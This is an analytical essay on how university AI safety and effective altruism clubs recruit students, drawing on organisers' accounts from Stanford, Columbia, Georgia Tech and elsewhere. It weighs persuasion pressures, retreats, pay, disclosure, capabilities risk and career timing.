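Most criticism from people who have run or joined campus groups concerns how the groups treat recruits, though some also doubt that the recruiting achieves its aims. The fullest account from Stanford is an 80,000 Hours interview, apparently from 2022, with Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former president of Stanford EA. No student recruited by SAIA or BASIS seems to have published a comparable account. Most of the other testimony comes from other campuses, and much of it concerns effective altruism groups, which use many of the same methods but also ask members to compare causes. Such testimony is evidence of what happened to particular people and how they felt about it, but not of how common their experiences were. It is also weak evidence about other campuses, as when an angry post from Columbia is applied to a reading group at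 Berkeley.

### Counting converts

Jeyapragasan first went to Stanford EA as an undergraduate and found the discussions rigorous but intimidating. The group then cared more about good arguments than about newcomers, and he didn't get properly involved for about three years. When he became president in 2019, he wanted anyone who might be interested to hear about the group. Its online introductory programme had 300 participants in one term during the pandemic. He later thought he had tried to turn the group into a "factory of impact", putting so much into outreach that he neglected its most committed members.

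Organisers have a reason to value each convert very highly. *Building a campus EA group in no time*, a guide by a Princeton organiser, suggests that someone who leads another person into an impactful career may have doubled their own lifetime impact. Jeyapragasan found similar reasoning persuasive, because a career lasts around 80,000 hours and persuading someone to change theirs takes far fewer. An organiser who works ten hours a week for 30 weeks and gains one convert has spent 300 hours, less than half a percent of a career. By that reasoning, spending an evening on the best arguments against the club's position looks like a mistake if the club loses a recruit as a result.

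Some groups have written this preference into their goals. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a University of British Columbia group whose organisers wanted at least four people to be working on AI safety within two years because of the group, and at least 15 to take the idea more seriously. A student who studied the arguments carefully and rejected them would count towards neither goal. The organisers later called their goals poorly specified.

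At Stanford, Mukobi warned that maximising the number of recruits was probably a bad strategy by itself. He also planned to consider members' skills, their sense of community, and the club's reputation among other students and AI professors. A club could do well on all of these without checking whether its members could state the case against their own views.

*University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group, describes how an organiser can end up favouring converts. At the end of an introductory course, he asked five participants which problem they considered most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two with no background in AI said AI safety. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for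 students from four universities and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously. These are small episodes, but they are easier to believe because he was describing his own mistakes.

The first commenter on his post pointed out that a group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The commenter's main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement. Stanford's organisers had already tried this on a small scale by founding SAIA. A separate club's purpose is clearer, since nobody joins it expecting a neutral comparison of AI with malaria, but its members also have less occasion to make that comparison.

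The Columbia writer suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, and thought that most students who became heavily involved already had compatible views. If so, the groups select like-minded people more than they change minds, which is less manipulative.

Jeyapragasan thought that a sales pitch often fails because people notice when someone is trying to trick them. He preferred to admit uncertainty and point people to further reading. This can be hard for full-time students, who may not have time to work through the counterarguments. The Centre for Effective Altruism has tried to address this by declining to support groups whose organisers agree with the movement's ideas but don't understand the arguments for them.

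There is some evidence that easy commitments don't last, though it comes from a giving campaign rather than an AI safety club. *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) describes One for the World, which asked students to pledge about 1% of their future income to charity. The interviewee, who had started a chapter at St Andrews and later worked for the organisation, said some students cancelled a year or two after leaving university, once payments had begun, because they earned less than expected or had never felt much connection to the pledge. Organisers who worked closely with a few students got far deeper commitment, which the interviewee found more disturbing.

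### Retreats, free food and pay

Three months after the Columbia writer got involved, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. At the retreat he heard many ideas he knew nothing about, and mostly nodded. Almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. He said it took him several months to "sober up".

His explanation is that newcomers at a retreat know few people, stand out if they disagree, and have no time to look up counterarguments. By the time they get home, they trust the people who made the claims. He also noticed that other members rewarded him socially for prioritising AI safety and asked for his reasons only when he stopped. Organisers could correct this fairly easily by asking new members who are worried about AI to explain why.

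edwardf8, a Carnegie Mellon student, gave a more mixed account of the workshop that the MIT and Harvard groups ran in March 2026. The student arrived thinking that companies exaggerated the race with China to escape regulation and that nobody should drop out of university. In one session, an Anthropic employee asked the audience how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various conditions. On the second day the student talked and thought from 10 in the morning until 5 the next morning, and later fell ill. A feeling of being alone lasted for days, and others who had been to such workshops described it too.

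Still, the student considered the workshop a great chance to hear new perspectives. It made working at an AI company seem more acceptable, but the student continued to favour strong regulation and plan on graduate school. Retreats also give people time to think about their careers among others who already do the work, which is hard to find during term. SAIA and BASIS held a joint retreat in 2023, but no participant seems to have described it.

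Free food puts much less pressure on students, who can eat and leave, although Mukobi chose his words poorly when he wrote that the audience at the introductory session would be "captive with free food and books for an hour". The plan's appeal to status is a more serious concern. Mukobi thought people often needed a sense of status to stay motivated, so he wanted to publicise members' prize money, invite professional guests and show that graduates got well-paid jobs. He hoped the club would eventually rank with Stanford's top entrepreneurship and technology societies.

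Machine Learning at Berkeley, a selective student club, has persuaded members to spend about 15 hours a week on projects and courses by offering status instead of pay. Status is a riskier incentive for an AI safety club, because a student who joins mainly to advance their career may not care whether they end up working on safety.

The timing of recruitment adds to the pressure. Jeyapragasan considered the start of the academic year far more important for recruiting than the rest, because students have free time then and form many of their strongest friendships. Stanford starts about three weeks later than most American universities, so several of his organisers travelled to other campuses to help recruit. The former St Andrews student found the movement's advice to student organisers "kind of terrifying", because it had 19-year-olds planning how to draw in other 19-year-olds.

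Mukobi would probably answer that many of these students were otherwise heading for finance, technology or consulting, where recruiters also offer money and prestige. That is a fair reply to criticism of the food and the job prospects, but a weaker one if a student's friendships come to depend on agreement, as the Columbia writer feared they could. Still, joining an AI safety club involves fewer expectations than joining effective altruism, which also includes views on what members should eat and where they should donate.

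Organisers give conflicting accounts of how pay affected them. The Columbia writer called his pay "outrageous" and said it did not make him take the role more seriously. Another student organiser said that funding had at least doubled the time they spent on their club. Open Philanthropy's surveys of organisers support the second account. Still, an organiser who depends on the money has a reason to keep quiet about new doubts, though this problem has shrunk since undergraduates stopped receiving stipends.

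### What the invitation left out

Mukobi's invitation emails made their subject clear, but he deliberately left out effective altruism so that SAIA could reach suitable students "without the direct EA association".

The omission matters if the missing fact would have changed a student's decision, as Mukobi expected it might for some good candidates. Such a student could reasonably feel misled on learning that one person led both clubs. In the club's defence, AI safety work doesn't require any belief particular to effective altruism, and student societies rarely explain their founders' philosophy in recruiting emails.

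One for the World made a similar choice for a less defensible reason. According to its former employee, it deliberately stopped mentioning effective altruism, probably because of the scandals over Sam Bankman-Fried and sexual harassment in the movement. Mukobi published his reasoning before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, so he can't have been avoiding that scandal.

A club could easily settle the matter by telling newcomers at the first meeting who founded it and who pays for it. It is not known whether SAIA did this. Stanford Effective Altruism now discloses the connection, stating on its forum profile that it sometimes works with SAIA on AI safety events.

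### Professors who disagreed

Mukobi's policy was not to seek out "unaligned" professors, because he feared that a public AI alignment club would look bad to people who thought the subject wasn't worth working on. Organisers would wait to approach them until the club had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until alignment and capabilities researchers were less divided.

The policy conflicted with other parts of his plan. He counted the club's reputation among AI professors as a measure of success, and he hoped to attach the club to the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

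Georgia Tech's group later took the opposite approach and met individually with about eight new professors, according to *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. The meetings led to several projects and to verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to a research centre. The dean of computing allowed the centre to go ahead. At Berkeley, professors now run Berkeley AI Risk themselves, with speakers from universities, civil society and industry.

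These examples are from a time when far more academics took the subject seriously, and the Georgia Tech organisers may have approached professors who were already sympathetic. In 2022, a new club might have had good reason to wait a few months. Mukobi said the first year departed significantly from some of the plan, so SAIA may also have dropped the policy. Distance from universities was still a problem elsewhere in March 2026. At the MIT and Harvard workshop, edwardf8 counted only one academic among the second day's speakers and concluded that the field was too hidden from the rest of the world.

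### Whether the training speeds up AI

A student who learns to do machine learning research for safety can use the same skills to make AI systems more powerful. Mukobi replied to this objection in four steps:

1. Organisers will select students who care about safety before training them, and will discuss the risks of capabilities jobs in one-to-one meetings. Most graduates should therefore go into safety.
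2. Even if the club produced equal numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, far more people already work on capabilities, so one more makes less difference there.
3. Only a small part of capabilities research is good enough to bring advanced AI closer, while safety research still has many easy problems that nobody has tackled.
4. The benefit of an extra safety researcher therefore outweighs the harm of an extra capabilities researcher.

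To see what the second step requires, suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on capabilities. One more person increases the safety workforce by 0.1% and the capabilities workforce by 0.002%, a fiftyfold difference. Mukobi's conclusion follows if a 1% increase in safety work does about as much good as a 1% increase in capabilities work does harm. The conclusion fails if the harm from a 1% increase is more than 50 times the good. Someone who believes that faster progress could lead to extinction might think the harm is that large.

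Another part of the plan undermines the third step. Mukobi defended wide recruitment partly by arguing that it would catch more of the few exceptional people. If a few exceptional people do most of the valuable safety work, the same is probably true of capabilities work. An exceptional recruit who moves to capabilities work could then be one of the few people who bring advanced AI closer.

The first step is therefore the most important, and clubs have some control over it. Research experience attracts ambitious students whether or not they care about safety, so holding a reading group first helps clubs see who does. BASIS weakened this check in 2023 by letting newcomers take the DeCal and start SPAR in the same semester.

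According to one commenter, eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which suggests that selection can work reasonably well. At that ratio, the training does more good than harm unless a capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. But this depends on how safety staff at AI companies are counted. If half of the eight had such jobs, and their work helped the companies release stronger systems enough to cancel out its benefits, the threshold would fall to four. MATS also recruits people who have mostly chosen the field already, so a student club's ratio could be worse.

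### Whether to work at an AI company

Some students from these groups go on to AI companies. Georgia Tech's group lists an Anthropic fellowship and Meta's alignment team among its members' placements, along with independent research organisations and policy fellowships. At the MIT and Harvard workshop, speakers from AI companies presented those companies as the best place to have an effect.

On October 8, 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that employees have much more information and far greater resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a club can't assume that every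 graduate on a safety team is making AI safer.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. He wrote that it needed people like his readers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so he could offer a practical alternative.

Others had already left, including Benton (2026), who explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* why he moved to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He thought competition pushed every leading company to invest too little in safety. His decision is a useful example for students because he left a company but stayed in the field.

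People can share this view of the danger and still stay at the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important Anthropic staff publicly endorsed the warning in Jacob Coxon's resignation. By staying, they can object to a decision before the public hears of it, and if they all left, the company might replace them with people who worry less.

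That argument suits senior staff better than new graduates, who have little say over when a company releases a model. A graduate's strongest reason to join is probably the training, which they could later use elsewhere. But a company may be harder to leave once someone has friends, savings and a reputation there. Bengio admitted that he had believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

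### Whether a degree takes too long

At Stanford in November 2026, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon what career advice he would give students. Coxon warned that they had about a year left for technical work. "You've got a year to add something," he said. Grayson reported that he meant at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

This is strange advice from someone who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of paying only lip service to a slowdown. It also seems to contradict Bengio's appeal of a month earlier. The quotation doesn't mention the companies, though, so Coxon may have been talking more about when technical work would matter than about where students should do it.

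A first-year who arrived in autumn 2026 would normally graduate in 2030. The quickest route through the programmes would be a reading group in the autumn, SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer, if MATS would take someone so junior. Even that would use up most of the year left on Coxon's forecast. Mukobi, commenting in 2022 as GabeM, thought that making a latecomer wait a term might not matter much compared with the time needed for courses and research before graduation. A ten-week wait would take up almost a fifth of the time left on Coxon's forecast.

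A University of Chicago organiser responded to this problem in a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a post about Georgia Tech's group. The organiser estimated that early research experience could save a beginner about a year, but that the beginner would still need three or more years to reach a good safety organisation, which is too slow if AI is about to transform research. The organiser argued that groups should train beginners anyway, because they can achieve much more if there are at least five years left. The organiser admitted a bias, since they thought short AI timelines much less likely than most organisers did.

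The choice can be put in numbers, again invented. Suppose a first-year who leaves university now would do 1 unit of good if there is only a year left, and 6 units if there is much longer. A student who stays would do nothing useful in the short case but 10 units in the long one. If p is the probability of the short case, then:

- leaving is worth p + 6(1 − p)
- staying is worth 10(1 − p)

Leaving is better only if p is above 80%. With the other values unchanged, the threshold is about 44% for a doctoral student who could do 5 units of good in the short case. So two students who agree about the forecast can still have good reasons to choose differently.

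Students might be able to study and act at the same time. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends answering government requests for comment, in which officials invite the public's views on a policy question. Students could focus on one to three parts of the question, possibly supervised by a professor, and find out whether policy work suits them. Coxon's own proposals need policy work. He wanted governments to limit training to 5% of AI computing and an international body to verify compliance, which would require people who understand law, diplomacy and computer chips.

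The same guide advises students not to give up full-time research to organise, and says that the most impactful careers from AI safety groups have often been those of the organisers. A commenter on *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI* doubted that general university groups were the best way to produce qualified applicants, because clubs spend so much time on activities that don't develop skills. If time is short, that is a reason to send keen students straight to a specialist programme.

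Urgency can itself pressure students. Stanford EA tells them in its manifesto that they are living through "a hinge of history". Leaving early is already a familiar idea at Stanford for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Three students reflect on decisions to leave Stanford* (Chan, 2026) profiled a technology leader who had left the business school and two undergraduates who were considering their plans. An organiser who advises a first-year to leave should say how uncertain the forecast is and help them find out whether they could return, because the student will suffer most of the harm if the forecast is wrong.
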